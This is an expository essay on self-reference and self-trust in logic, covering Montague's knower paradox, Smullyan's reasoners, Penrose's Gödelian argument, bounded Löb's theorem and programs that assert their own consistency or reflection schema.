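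The argument uses a new predicate K, added to the language of arithmetic, where K(⌜φ⌝) means that the reasoner knows φ. It assumes nothing about how the reasoner comes to know things, and the reasoner need not be a machine. Everyone agrees on *factivity*, the principle that whatever the reasoner knows is true: K(⌜φ⌝) → φ. In 1963 Montague showed that factivity contradicts arithmetic if one also accepts *necessitation*, the rule that lets one infer K(⌜φ⌝) after deriving φ. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (Ghari 2014) gives the proof in seven lines.

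1. D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K(⌜D⌝) → D, by factivity.
3. K(⌜D⌝) → ¬K(⌜D⌝), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(⌜D⌝), from line 3.
5. D, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(⌜D⌝), from line 5 by necessitation.
7. A contradiction, from lines 4 and 6.

D means "the reasoner does not know this sentence". Lines 1 to 5 prove D, and a reasoner that can follow the proof would seem to know D, but by line 4 it doesn't. The argument is parallel to Halbach's except at line 6, where necessitation replaces PA's ability to check what a program has printed. Ghari adds that the argument needs only Robinson arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on induction, and that Tarski's theorem is a special case, because a truth predicate would satisfy both factivity and necessitation.

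The original version of 1960 has no such rule and lists every premise instead. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, set it out. It uses a sentence D that is equivalent to K(⌜¬D⌝), "the reasoner knows that this sentence is false", and three premises:

- E1: K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. If the reasoner knows ¬D, then ¬D is true.
- E2: K(⌜E1⌝). The reasoner knows E1.
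- E3: If ¬D is derivable from E1 and the reasoner knows E1, then it knows ¬D.

The derivation is as follows.

1. D → K(⌜¬D⌝), by the choice of D.
2. D → ¬D, from line 1 and E1.
3. ¬D, from line 2.
4. ¬D is derivable from E1, because lines 1 to 3 have just derived it.
5. K(⌜¬D⌝), from line 4, E2 and E3.
6. D, from line 5 by the choice of D.

Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other. E2 makes explicit a premise that the seven-line proof leaves implicit, namely that the reasoner knows an instance of its own factivity. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, points out that applying necessitation once to factivity yields this premise. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) attributes the paradox to the assumption that the knower knows its own truthfulness.

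Philosophers disagree about which premise to give up. Hardly anyone gives up factivity, according to de Vos and colleagues, but philosophers do dispute closure, the principle behind E3. Dean argues in *Montague’s Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic* for rejecting the unrestricted rule of necessitation. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) counts factivity and closure as practically unassailable, which leaves knowledge of factivity as the premise to doubt. If that is right, everything a reasoner knows can be true without the reasoner knowing that it is.

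Another conclusion many logicians drew from Montague's theorem is that knowledge and necessity should be operators, which attach directly to a sentence as "not" does, rather than predicates of coded sentences. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, argues that this change alone does not remove the paradox. Ghari's modal version of the theorem shows why, since factivity and necessitation are inconsistent for operators too if the language has sentences that refer to themselves. The proposal also does not help with a reasoner that prints arithmetic, because Out_A is a predicate of codes and the diagonal lemma applies to it however we treat knowledge.

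### Smullyan's reasoners

In the paper *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986) and the book *Forever Undecided* (1987), Raymond Smullyan, who invented the printing machine puzzle, restated these results as theorems about people who reason about their own beliefs. He classified such reasoners by how much they believe about themselves. Below, Bp means "the reasoner believes p".

- A reasoner of *type 1* believes all tautologies, and believes q whenever it believes both p and p → q.
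- A reasoner of *type 2* also believes that its beliefs are closed in this way. It believes every proposition of the form (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq.
- A reasoner of *type 3* is also *normal*: whenever it believes p, it believes Bp.
- A reasoner of *type 4* also believes that it is normal. It believes every proposition of the form Bp → BBp.

A reasoner is *accurate* if all its beliefs are true. It is *conceited* if it believes that it is accurate, in the sense that it believes Bp → p for every p.

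Smullyan replaced the diagonal lemma with an island on which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the proposition that the native is a knight, and let Bk mean that the visitor believes k at some point. The island's rules imply that k is true exactly when the native's statement is true, so a visitor who believes the rules believes k ↔ ¬Bk.

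Suppose the visitor is a conceited reasoner of type 1. It reasons: "If he were a knave, his statement would be false, so I would at some point believe that he is a knight. Since I am always right, he would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. So he is a knight." The visitor now believes k. Since knights tell the truth, it also believes ¬Bk, that it will never believe k. This second belief is false, so the reasoner's belief in its own accuracy has led it into error. If the reasoner is also normal, it believes Bk too, which makes its beliefs inconsistent.

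Belief in one's own consistency leads to the same result, but only for reasoners with more self-knowledge. Suppose the visitor is of type 4 and believes it is consistent. It reasons: "If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe that I believe it. I will also believe what he said, that I never believe it, so I will be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I will never believe he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight." The visitor now believes k and, by normality, Bk, but it has already concluded ¬Bk, so it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second theorem. Löb's theorem also has a version for reasoners. Suppose that for every q there is some p such that a type 4 reasoner believes p ↔ (Bp → q). Then the reasoner is *modest*, which means that it believes Bq → q only if it believes q.

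The theorem about consistency also applies to the surprise test. Ghari reports an analysis by Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz, in which "the students know the day" means that they can prove it. The students can rule out the last day of the week if they assume their own beliefs are consistent. To rule out the earlier days too, they would have to prove this consistency, which they cannot do. The teacher can therefore hold a surprise test on any day except the last.

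Standard logics of knowledge and belief describe reasoners that Smullyan's theorems rule out. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists four conditions that together imply Löb's theorem: sentences of the form p ↔ (Bp → q), closure under inference, the principle Bp → BBp, and necessitation. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, satisfies the last three (Bp → BBp is derived rather than an axiom). It also has factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true, as an axiom, so a reasoner that obeys S5 knows every sentence once the self-referential sentences are added. Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, has the same defect. The usual logic of belief, KD45, lacks factivity, but its axiom that the reasoner never believes a contradiction is enough to make it inconsistent once those sentences are added.

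A defender of these logics can reply that they contain no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people understand such sentences, and that logicians already use some, such as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence," to define common knowledge. He proposes two weaker systems that he calls Löb-safe. Any such system that keeps factivity has to give up more than Bp → BBp, because Montague derives a contradiction without it, from factivity, necessitation and one self-referential sentence.

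### Penrose's second argument

The same reasoning was at the centre of a dispute about whether human minds are machines. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose gave two arguments from Gödel's theorem that they are not. The second has roughly this form:

1. Suppose that my mathematical abilities are exactly those of some program F.
2. I believe that my mathematical reasoning is sound. On the supposition that I am F, F is therefore sound.
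3. Let F′ be the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F. On the same supposition F′ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true.
4. I have now derived the Gödel sentence of F′ from the supposition that I am F. Since I have only the abilities of F, the system F′ can derive it as well.
5. But no sound system derives its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F, whichever program F may be.

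The philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Daryl McCullough argued separately in 1995 that Penrose had blamed the wrong premise. Step 2 leads to a contradiction without any supposition about F, provided that the reasoner knows what it has derived, so a reasoner that is not a machine would face the same contradiction. On their view, the argument shows that Penrose cannot consistently be certain of his own soundness, and leaves open whether he is a machine.

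In a 1996 reply, Penrose objected that he had in mind only soundness for Π_1 sentences of arithmetic. This reply has some force against a proof like Montague's, in which the reasoner has to trust itself about D. D contains the predicate K, so it is not a sentence of arithmetic, and a reasoner that trusts itself only about Π_1 sentences of arithmetic cannot use line 2 of the proof.

However, the contradiction then depends on another assumption in step 1, that the reasoner is F and knows this. It can then replace "I know φ" with "F prints φ". Since 0=1 counts as a Π_1 sentence, the reasoner can conclude that F never prints 0=1, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. The limited argument thus rules out a machine that trusts its own Π_1 results and knows which program it is, but not one that doesn't know its own program. William Reinhardt's theorem, for which *A Dichotomy in Machine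 Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof, also leaves the latter case open.

### The argument without machines

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a similar objection to the philosopher John Lucas's 1961 argument against mechanism. Lucas had claimed that he could see the truth of the Gödel sentence for any machine supposedly equivalent to his mind. Schwarz applies Montague's proof to himself. He seems to know the axioms of PA and the one instance of factivity that the proof uses, so he should be able to follow it and come to know D. But the axioms and factivity together imply that he does not know D. If we resolve this contradiction by denying that following a proof always gives knowledge of its conclusion, then Lucas cannot simply assume that he knows the Gödel sentence after following its proof.

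A critic might suspect that this paradox is just the liar paradox again, since knowledge includes truth. A commenter on Schwarz's essay supported this by replacing knowledge with a predicate K*(⌜φ⌝), which means "φ is true, and there is no inscription of φ in neon letters on the far side of the moon". This predicate is factive, and the first five lines of Montague's proof still work for it, proving both a sentence G and ¬K*(⌜G⌝). If G is true, it seems to follow that G is written in neon letters on the far side of the moon. Pure logic cannot prove that, so the problem probably comes from truth rather than from anything special to knowledge.

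Schwarz's second argument avoids this objection because it concerns belief, which can be false. He defines a formula BC(⌜φ⌝) meaning that φ is deducible in PA from sentences that he believes. If a program can list his beliefs, BC satisfies the three derivability conditions. So if his beliefs are consistent with PA, the sentence "0=1 is not deducible from what I believe" is not deducible from them in PA.

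He then drops the assumption that a program can list his beliefs. This puts only the third condition in doubt, that BC(⌜φ⌝) implies BC(⌜BC(⌜φ⌝)⌝). To restore it he assumes *positive introspection*, that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. Suppose that φ is deducible from his beliefs A₁, …, Aₙ. By introspection, he also believes "I believe A₁", …, "I believe Aₙ". That φ follows from A₁, …, Aₙ is provable in PA, because this only requires checking one finite proof. So "φ is deducible from what I believe" follows from his beliefs. Löb's theorem then applies even if no machine could reproduce his mind. The theorem also requires him to accept the principle of positive introspection, since its proof uses the third condition as a premise. Smullyan's distinction between types 3 and 4 reflects the same requirement.

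Schwarz concluded that one cannot consistently believe that one's mathematical beliefs are consistent. In April 2026 he conceded a gap in this step. The theorem is about a particular formula, ¬BC(⌜0=1⌝), and a person can believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing that formula. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0=0 could do this. The gap does not arise for a reasoner that prints sentences of arithmetic, because it can assert its consistency only by printing a formula.

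### What the arguments assume

None of the arguments depends on how intelligent the reasoner is. They depend on four assumptions.

- *Closure.* The reasoner draws the consequences of what it accepts. In Halbach's argument, a reasoner that prints lines 1 and 2 and never goes on to print γ does not contradict itself.
- *Awareness of its own beliefs.* The step from γ to "I print γ" needs the reasoner to register what it has concluded. A program that contains PA and is deductively closed cannot lack this awareness, because PA proves every true report of its output. For a knower or a believer one has to assume it.
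- *Enough arithmetic.* The reasoner must have a sentence such as D, and must accept that D is equivalent to "I do not know D". Robinson arithmetic provides this. On Smullyan's island a remark by a native does the same work.
- *Classical logic.* The proofs in fact use less than this. Intuitionistic logic, which does not accept that every sentence is true or false, still allows the step from "K(⌜D⌝) implies ¬K(⌜D⌝)" to "¬K(⌜D⌝)". To block the proofs, a logic would have to forbid using the same supposition twice, or tolerate some contradictions without letting every sentence follow.

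It might seem that one could weaken the arithmetic without much loss, or replace closure with a limit on the length of proofs.

### Very weak arithmetic

The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Their language has subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication. One can still write "x times y is z" by using division, but the theories do not prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem therefore fails for them. It relies on the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable, but a proof that another proof exists has a far larger code than the original, and these theories cannot prove that numbers that large exist. Willard could then add an axiom stating that the whole theory, including this axiom, is consistent. He showed by ordinary mathematics that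 the resulting theory is consistent.

The theories can prove their own consistency only because they prove less about numbers. In results Willard published in 2001, a theory that proves that all sums exist, but not all products, can prove its consistency only for proofs that don't use lemmas. A theory that proves its consistency for ordinary proofs cannot prove that all sums exist. By a theorem of Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay, it cannot even prove that every number has a successor.

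Willard's theories are exceptions to the second incompleteness theorem as people usually understand it. But they assert their consistency, not their truthfulness. Willard found that they do not prove their own reflection schema, only an approximation to it. Halbach's argument indicates why weakening the arithmetic in this way does not help. The argument needs a self-referential sentence and the ability to confirm what one has proved, both of which Willard's theories have, and it does not use the principle they lack.

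### A limit on proof length

A real program cannot search through all proofs. Suppose a reasoner prints only the sentences that have a proof in PA of at most k symbols. Its output is not deductively closed, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it directly. Let □_k φ mean "φ has a proof in PA of at most k symbols". For any given k and φ, PA proves □_k φ → φ. If φ has a proof that short, PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, PA can prove that □_k φ is false by checking the finitely many candidates, and the implication again follows.

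So each member of the bounded schema is provable, which is what a reasoner that trusts itself would want, but the proofs may be too long. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) notes that PA can prove that a search up to k symbols fails, but that proof may itself have more than k symbols, in which case the reasoner never finds it.

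A single short proof that covers all values of k would solve this problem, and the bounded form of Löb's theorem shows what such a proof would lead to. Andrew Critch proved it in 2019, and Duclaux and colleagues restate it for a system S that consists of PA and two extra constants. Let φ[k] be a formula whose only free variable is k. Suppose that for some number k₁, S proves

∀k > k₁ (□_k φ[k] → φ[k]).

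Then there is a number k₂ such that for every k greater than k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

The theorem needs three things from S:

1. S extends PA, so that it can express every computable function.
2. S writes numbers in binary. In stroke notation the number k takes about k symbols, and since a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, no sentence that mentions k would have a proof of at most k symbols. In binary, k takes only about log k symbols.
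3. S can check its own proofs at a bounded cost, and can prove that it can. If φ[k] has a proof of length ℓ, then "φ[k] has a proof of length ℓ" must have a proof whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in ℓ, and S must prove this for all k at once.

Critch had assumed that the bound in the last condition grows only in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues prove a bound for S that is a polynomial of degree 16, and show that this is enough for the theorem. Its proof applies the checking step only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and for large k a polynomial in that length is still far smaller than k. They checked the whole argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

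Their main example uses the theorem harmlessly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. A program reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. But S can prove that if "both copies cooperate" has a proof of at most k symbols, then both copies cooperate, because they would find the proof. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so both copies cooperate.

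The theorem is a problem for a reasoner that vouches for itself. Let φ[k] be the sentence 0=1 for every k. If S proved that, for all large k, there is no proof of 0=1 with at most k symbols, then S would prove 0=1. The same holds for any other sentence. If S proves that the length-limited reasoner is right about a sentence whatever the limit, the reasoner will print that sentence once the limit is large enough.

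The theorem does not rule out asserting consistency for one limit at a time. Pudlák showed in 1986 that PA can prove "no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction" with a proof of length polynomial in k, and that these proofs cannot be shorter than some fixed power of k. A reasoner with a large limit can therefore print that a reasoner with a much smaller limit is consistent. It is harder to determine whether it can do so for a limit almost as large as its own. Duclaux and colleagues could not settle the outcome of some of their games because it depends on whether S can prove, in little more than k symbols, that none of its own proofs of up to nearly k symbols ends in a contradiction.

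## The view that a reasoner can assert it by leaving some consequences unsaid

Christiano proposed giving up closure. He argued that a good player of his game prints true statements about itself, including Con(A), but does not print everything that follows from what it has printed. He made this argument in a blog post, "Confronting Incompleteness", and defended it in the comments on a forum post that GreaterWrong (2011) lists under 22 December 2011.

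One critic there objected that the game has no best player, since any truthful program A omits a truth that another program can print. Christiano replied that this does not help A. If A is an emulation of your brain, someone else can print the sentence A has to omit, but A cannot. A can print the theorems of some formal system, add the consistency of as many systems as it can think of, and then add Con(A). He guessed that most mathematicians would expect a player to print every logical implication of anything it prints, as he had himself. His critics preferred to move to a larger closed system with Con(A) among its axioms.

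Christiano did not commit to a particular construction. Simple programs confirm his view for the reflection schema and the sentences T_n. For Con(A), the most obvious program contradicts itself, and one that works takes more care to construct.

### A reasoner that prints its own reflection schema

Let A be a program that alternates between printing the next theorem of PA and the next sentence of the form Out_A(⌜φ⌝) → φ, so that it eventually prints every theorem of PA and an instance of this reflection schema for every sentence φ. A has access to the formula Out_A by the recursion theorem. Unlike the closed program that printed 0=1, A draws no conclusions from the reflection schema.

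Let R(φ) be the sentence Out_A(⌜φ⌝) → φ. If the theorems of PA are true, then everything A outputs is true. The proof is by induction on the length of R(φ). Take any R(φ), and suppose all shorter sentences of this form are true.

1. If A never prints φ, the "if" part of R(φ) is false, so R(φ) is true.
2. If A prints φ because φ is a theorem of PA, then φ is true, so R(φ) is true.
3. If A prints φ because φ is itself a reflection sentence R(ψ), then φ is shorter than R(φ), because R(φ) contains φ as its second half. So φ is true by the supposition, and R(φ) is true.

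These are the only cases, so every R(φ) is true and A is truthful.

For example, R(0=1) is true because A never prints 0=1. R(R(0=1)) is true because A does print R(0=1), which is true. Each reflection sentence is about the truth of a shorter sentence, so none can be about its own truth, either directly or through a circle of other sentences. The earlier argument about U_n, which does apply to itself, needed an assumption about how code numbers grow. This proof doesn't, because R(φ) contains the sentence φ as well as its code.

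The proof uses only one fact about PA, that its theorems are true. The programmer could replace PA with any stronger system whose theorems are true, and the program could still print its whole reflection schema. Asserting its own truthfulness therefore doesn't limit what else a reasoner can print about numbers.

PA cannot prove all the sentences R(φ). If it could, the PA-printer's output would already include them, and by Halbach's argument PA would be inconsistent. So A prints its reflection schema because the programmer put it there, not because A derives it from its axioms. We know that the schema is true from an argument about A that goes beyond PA. If the programmer added a line that prints 0=1, the program would still print its reflection schema, but R(0=1) would be false.

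### Which consequences it leaves out

Halbach's argument against closed reasoners also shows that A must leave out its own Gödel sentence, G. The argument's two premises are G ↔ ¬Out_A(⌜G⌝) and Out_A(⌜G⌝) → G. A prints the first because it is a theorem of PA and the second because it is R(G). As before, they imply ¬Out_A(⌜G⌝), and therefore G.

G would be false if A printed it, and A is truthful, so A never prints G. G is therefore true. The deduction is valid, and its premises and conclusion are all true, but they stay true only as long as A doesn't print the conclusion.

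A closed program that prints its own reflection schema has its own output predicate and its own G. It too prints the two premises, and then prints G, which makes G false. The equivalence is a theorem of PA and remains true, so printing G must also falsify the other premise, the program's reflection sentence for G.

A reasoner can assert a sentence equivalent to G and remain truthful. Suppose we change the program so that it also prints ¬Out_A(⌜G⌝), the sentence "I do not print G", where Out_A and G now refer to the changed program. The program then prints only theorems of PA, reflection sentences and this one addition. The sentence G that the diagonal lemma constructs is none of these. It differs in form from the addition and from every reflection sentence, and PA does not prove it, because the program would then print it and PA would have proved a falsehood. So the addition is true, and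 the proof by length shows that the other outputs are true as well. The program prints "I do not print G" and prints that this is equivalent to G, but it does not print G. Because the output predicate is about exact strings of symbols, a truthful program that cannot print G can still print other sentences with the same content.

Omitting only G would not be enough. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬Out_A(x) ∧ x=x gives a different sentence that is also true exactly if A does not print it. Adding more trivial clauses gives as many such sentences as one likes, and each follows from PA and the reflection schema by the same argument.

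On the other hand, the program described here omits much that it could safely print. R(0=1) and the fact that A prints every theorem of PA together imply that PA is consistent. A does not print this, because it is neither a theorem of PA nor a reflection sentence. But it is true whatever A prints, so the programmer can add it to A's starting axioms. A must omit only those consequences, like G, whose truth depends on A not printing them.

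### A reasoner that says it is truthful at every level

A program can also remain truthful while printing the theorems of PA and the sentences T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, which assert its truthfulness level by level.

T_m is a Π_(m+1) sentence, so it counts as a Σ_n sentence only if n is at least m+2. Suppose again that the theorems of PA are true.

1. T_1 and T_2 are true. None of the sentences T_m is Σ_1 or Σ_2, so the only sentences that T_1 and T_2 cover are theorems of PA.
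2. Now take any n greater than 2, and suppose that T_1, …, T_(n−1) are all true. The Σ_n sentences that A prints are theorems of PA and the sentences T_1, …, T_(n−2). All of these are true, so T_n is true.

By induction, every T_n is true. As with the reflection schema, each assertion affirms the truth only of sentences that come earlier in some order, but here the sentences are ordered by complexity rather than length.

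This program asserts more than the previous one, since the sentences T_n imply the whole reflection schema and also some general statements. It too has to leave out some consequences, because when G is a Π_1 sentence, T_2 already implies "if A prints G, then G", and G follows as before.

By contrast, U_n applies to itself when A prints it, because it is a Π_n sentence stating that every Π_n sentence A prints is true. Suppose a program prints the theorems of PA and every U_n about itself. The Π_n sentences it prints are theorems of PA and U_1, …, U_n. If U_1, …, U_(n−1) are true, then every Π_n sentence the program prints, other than U_n itself, is true. We saw that, with the usual coding and truth predicates, U_n is then true as well. By induction, every U_n is true, so this program is truthful too. The proof no longer works with unusual coding.

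### Why the obvious program fails for Con(A)

Con(A) looks like a weaker claim than any of these, because a truthful reasoner is always consistent. Christiano singled it out as something a good player would print. The obvious program A obtains its own code, prints Con(A), and then prints all the theorems of PA. Its output is contradictory even though it draws no consequences from Con(A).

1. PA proves that A prints Con(A), because this happens after finitely many steps.
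2. PA proves that A prints every theorem of PA, because A's code contains a complete PA-printer. In particular, PA proves: if PA proves ¬Con(A), then A prints ¬Con(A).
3. By lines 1 and 2, PA proves: if PA proves ¬Con(A), then A prints both Con(A) and its negation.
4. So PA proves: if PA proves ¬Con(A), then ¬Con(A).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬Con(A).
6. So A prints ¬Con(A), although it has already printed Con(A).

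The derivation needs only two facts about A, that it prints Con(A) and that it prints every theorem of PA, and both are provable in PA. It doesn't assume that PA is true or even consistent. It works whether A prints Con(A) at the beginning or a million steps later. Stephen Kleene described the same danger in axiom systems. He showed how to write an axiom that asserts the consistency of the system it belongs to, and noted that such a system may still be inconsistent.

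A reasoner can print every T_n in this way but not Con(A), because Con(A) applies to its own negation. It implies that A does not print both Con(A) and ¬Con(A), so once A has printed Con(A), the sentence can be true only if PA does not prove ¬Con(A). T_n does not apply to its own negation, because T_n is only about Σ_n sentences and its negation is a Σ_(n+1) sentence. Likewise, U_n is only about Π_n sentences, and its negation is Σ_n. PA can prove that the program prints ¬T_n if PA proves ¬T_n, but this does not show that T_n would be false, so Löb's theorem cannot be applied.

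### Programs that can assert their consistency

A program can print Con(A) safely only if PA cannot prove line 2. One example is M, the modified PA-printer, which skips any theorem that directly contradicts an earlier output. As we saw, PA proves Con(M), so M prints it. M in fact prints every theorem of PA, but PA cannot prove that it does. If PA could prove this, it could also prove, using Con(M), that PA never proves both a sentence and its negation. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

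One can also give M its own reflection schema. The program then goes through the theorems of PA and its own reflection sentences, skipping any that directly contradict an earlier output. Because of this check, PA still proves that the program is consistent. The proof by length still shows that every sentence the program considers is true, so it never skips any. The result is a single truthful reasoner that prints all the theorems of PA, every sentence of its own reflection schema, and a statement of its own consistency.

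However, M without the schema is a poor illustration of Christiano's view, because it is deductively closed and so leaves no consequence unsaid. His remark that A cannot print all the consequences of Con(A) is therefore not true of every program. M also gains nothing in the game by asserting its consistency, because Con(M) is a theorem of PA and the ordinary PA-printer also prints it.

A different program fits his description better. Let B be a program that prints Con(B) and then every theorem of PA except E and ¬¬E, where E is the sentence "B prints both some sentence and its negation" and Con(B) is ¬E. E and ¬¬E are the only sentences that directly contradict Con(B), because Con(B) is the negation of E and ¬¬E is the negation of Con(B).

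1. If PA is consistent, then Con(B) is true. No two theorems of PA are direct negations of each other, and B never prints the two sentences that would directly contradict Con(B).
2. If PA is inconsistent, then Con(B) is false. PA then proves everything, so B prints both 0=1 and ¬(0=1).
3. PA can carry out both of these arguments, so PA proves that Con(B) holds if and only if PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove Con(B).

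Con(B) is therefore a true sentence that the PA-printer never prints. Since E is false and PA proves only truths, PA proves neither E nor ¬¬E, so B still prints everything that the PA-printer prints, despite the ban on those two sentences. B also prints one more truth, Con(B), which is about B itself.

B cannot print all the consequences of Con(B) and remain consistent. Suppose a program B′ prints Con(B′) and then every theorem of PA + Con(B′), again leaving out the two sentences that directly contradict Con(B′). If PA + Con(B′) is inconsistent, B′ prints both 0=1 and its negation, so Con(B′) is false. PA proves this conditional, so PA + Con(B′) proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + Con(B′) is therefore inconsistent, and B′ prints both 0=1 and its negation.

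This is the situation that Christiano described. Printing Con(B) adds a truth to B's output, but B would lose the game if it tried to print everything that follows. A programmer can still have B print some consequences of Con(B), such as the consistency of PA, which is true whatever B does.

### Peano's smart children

In *Peano's Smart Children*, Visser (1989) studied a family of systems with built-in consistency. Each proves the same theorems as PA if PA is consistent, but has a procedure for correcting itself if PA is inconsistent. The two best-known systems originate with Rosser and Feferman. Visser also discusses one by Kreisel and one by Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna.

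| System | Which theorems of PA it accepts | What PA proves about it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosser | Those with a proof such that no shorter proof establishes the negation | It never accepts 0=1 |
| Kreisel | Those whose proofs turn up before the search has found proofs of both a sentence and its negation | It never accepts both φ and ¬φ |
| Bernardi and Montagna | Those that are consistent, by propositional logic, with everything it accepted earlier | It never accepts both φ and ¬φ, and it is closed under modus ponens |
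| Feferman | Those that follow from a consistent initial part of the list of PA's axioms | It is consistent, and closed under all of first-order logic |

(Modus ponens is the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ.)

Whether the list can come to contain a contradiction depends on the exact form of the check. One of Visser's variants adds a theorem φ to its list unless ¬φ is already there. Suppose φ is added first and PA later turns out to prove ¬φ as well. The system then checks for ¬¬φ, doesn't find it, and adds ¬φ to a list that already contains φ. The program M avoids this by checking in both directions. The Bernardi–Montagna system would also stop a reasoner from listing 0=0, then (0=0 → 0=1), and then ¬(0=1), which contradict one another only when taken together.

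As long as PA is consistent, none of these checks excludes a theorem. If PA were inconsistent, Kreisel's system would accept only finitely many sentences and then stop. Rosser's would accept infinitely many, because for every sentence φ it would accept at least one of φ, ¬φ, ¬¬φ and so on. The system of Bernardi and Montagna would accept either φ or ¬φ for every φ. PA can't prove that it is consistent, so it can't prove that these systems accept all of its theorems.

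Löb's theorem also fails for such systems. Visser points out that in Rosser's system 0=0 and 0=1 are each provably equivalent to their own acceptance, since PA proves that the system accepts 0=0 and doesn't accept 0=1. One of these sentences is provable and the other is refutable, so Löb's positive answer to Henkin's question doesn't carry over. PA can also prove the reflection instance "if the system accepts 0=1, then 0=1" without proving 0=1.

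As with M and B, a program can list what the first three systems in the table accept without ever having to take anything back. According to a result of Feferman's that Visser cites, PA cannot prove both that such a system is consistent and that it is closed under the rules of first-order logic. So if a reasoner only adds to its output, PA can prove the reasoner consistent only if PA cannot prove that it prints all the logical consequences of its output. M does print them all, but PA can't prove that it does.

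Feferman's own system escapes this restriction by a different kind of self-correction. Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, examined what Gödel's second theorem requires of the formula that describes a system's axioms. He later recalled in *My route to arithmetization* that he was troubled because the same axioms can be defined in many non-equivalent ways, which leaves it unclear which sentence expresses the system's consistency. He proved that the theorem holds if the formula in effect defines an axiom as a sentence that a search will find. To show that some such condition is necessary, he described the axioms of PA as the longest consistent initial part of the usual list. If PA is consistent, this is the whole list. Under this description, PA proves its own consistency.

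Visser explains Feferman's system as a program that can retract earlier results. The program lists the proofs of PA one by one. If it reaches a proof of a contradiction, it finds the axiom in that proof that comes last in the list of PA's axioms. It crosses out every proof listed so far that uses this axiom or a later one, and skips such proofs from then on. It does the same for any further contradiction. The theorems of Feferman's system are the conclusions of the proofs that the program lists and never crosses out.

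PA can prove, for each of its proofs, that the program will never cross it out. This is because each proof uses only finitely many axioms, and PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms, as Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952. But PA cannot prove the general statement that the program never crosses out any proof, since that would amount to proving the consistency of PA. Likewise, for the program that prints k=k at each step, PA proves every instance of the reflection schema but not the general statement.

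Feferman later noticed a result he had overlooked in 1960, which restricts the unusual descriptions further. If a finite part of PA proves, for each axiom and for nothing else, that it meets a given description, then PA does not prove the consistency statement based on that description, whatever form the description takes. Feferman's own description avoids this result because no finite part of PA proves that each of the axioms meets it. *A smart child of Peano's* (1995) gives a complete set of laws for a close relative of Feferman's system. This related system accepts φ if some consistent fragment of PA with limited induction proves φ. One of the laws is that if PA proves φ, then PA also proves that the related system accepts φ.

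Feferman's system is an odd fit for Christiano's game. A player loses as soon as it prints a falsehood, even if it later withdraws the sentence. Feferman's system proves that the set of sentences the program never withdraws is consistent, and if PA were inconsistent, that set would differ from the set of sentences the program had printed.

### Two buttons

A commenter who had read Christiano's posts argued that a reasoner that prints both premises of a short argument, but never the conclusion, may still understand what it has printed. The discussion was about whether human beings could ever recognise a Gödel sentence for the human mind. The argument that they could not starts from our general proof that Gödel sentences are true. If we recognised a sentence as our own Gödel sentence, we would therefore have proved it, but we are supposed to be unable to prove it.

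In reply, the commenter imagined a consistent humanity inside a computer simulation that keeps a public list of every mathematical statement it has found to be true. One day these people discover the simulation's source code, which lets them construct a sentence G of arithmetic that is true if and only if G never appears on the list. If they put G on the list, G is false and they have made a mistake. If they never do, G is true, and they can all see that it is. They then recognise a truth that they cannot put on the list, and no contradiction follows. So the list is not a correct formal account of what these people understand to be true.

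The commenter illustrated the point with an imagined experiment that tests whether you can understand simple electric circuits. You sit in a room with a red button and a green button, below a red light and a green light. Pressing a button turns on one of the lights. Your task is to predict which light will come on and press the button of the same colour. The red button is wired to the green light, and the green button to the red light. You may understand this circuit perfectly, but you cannot show it by completing the task, because whichever button you press, the light of the other colour comes on.

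Pressing a button here both expresses a prediction and causes the event the prediction is about. Likewise, printing G asserts that A does not print G and also makes this false. Someone watching you through a window can predict the light correctly by writing its colour on paper, just as another program can print A's sentence G. You could also write on paper yourself if the rules allowed it, and the program that prints "I do not print G" instead of G does something like this.

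The example works because you can understand the circuit without pressing a button, and a program can refrain from printing a sentence. It is less clear how a reasoner could refrain from knowing something. If some formula expressed "humanity understands φ", the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to "humanity does not understand this sentence", and leaving that sentence off a list would not help. The commenter conceded that there may be such a formula. It would probably have to describe the individual neurons in every human mind, which would make it far too long for humans to recognise its meaning. The commenter guessed that no finite formula could express what minds of unlimited size understand.

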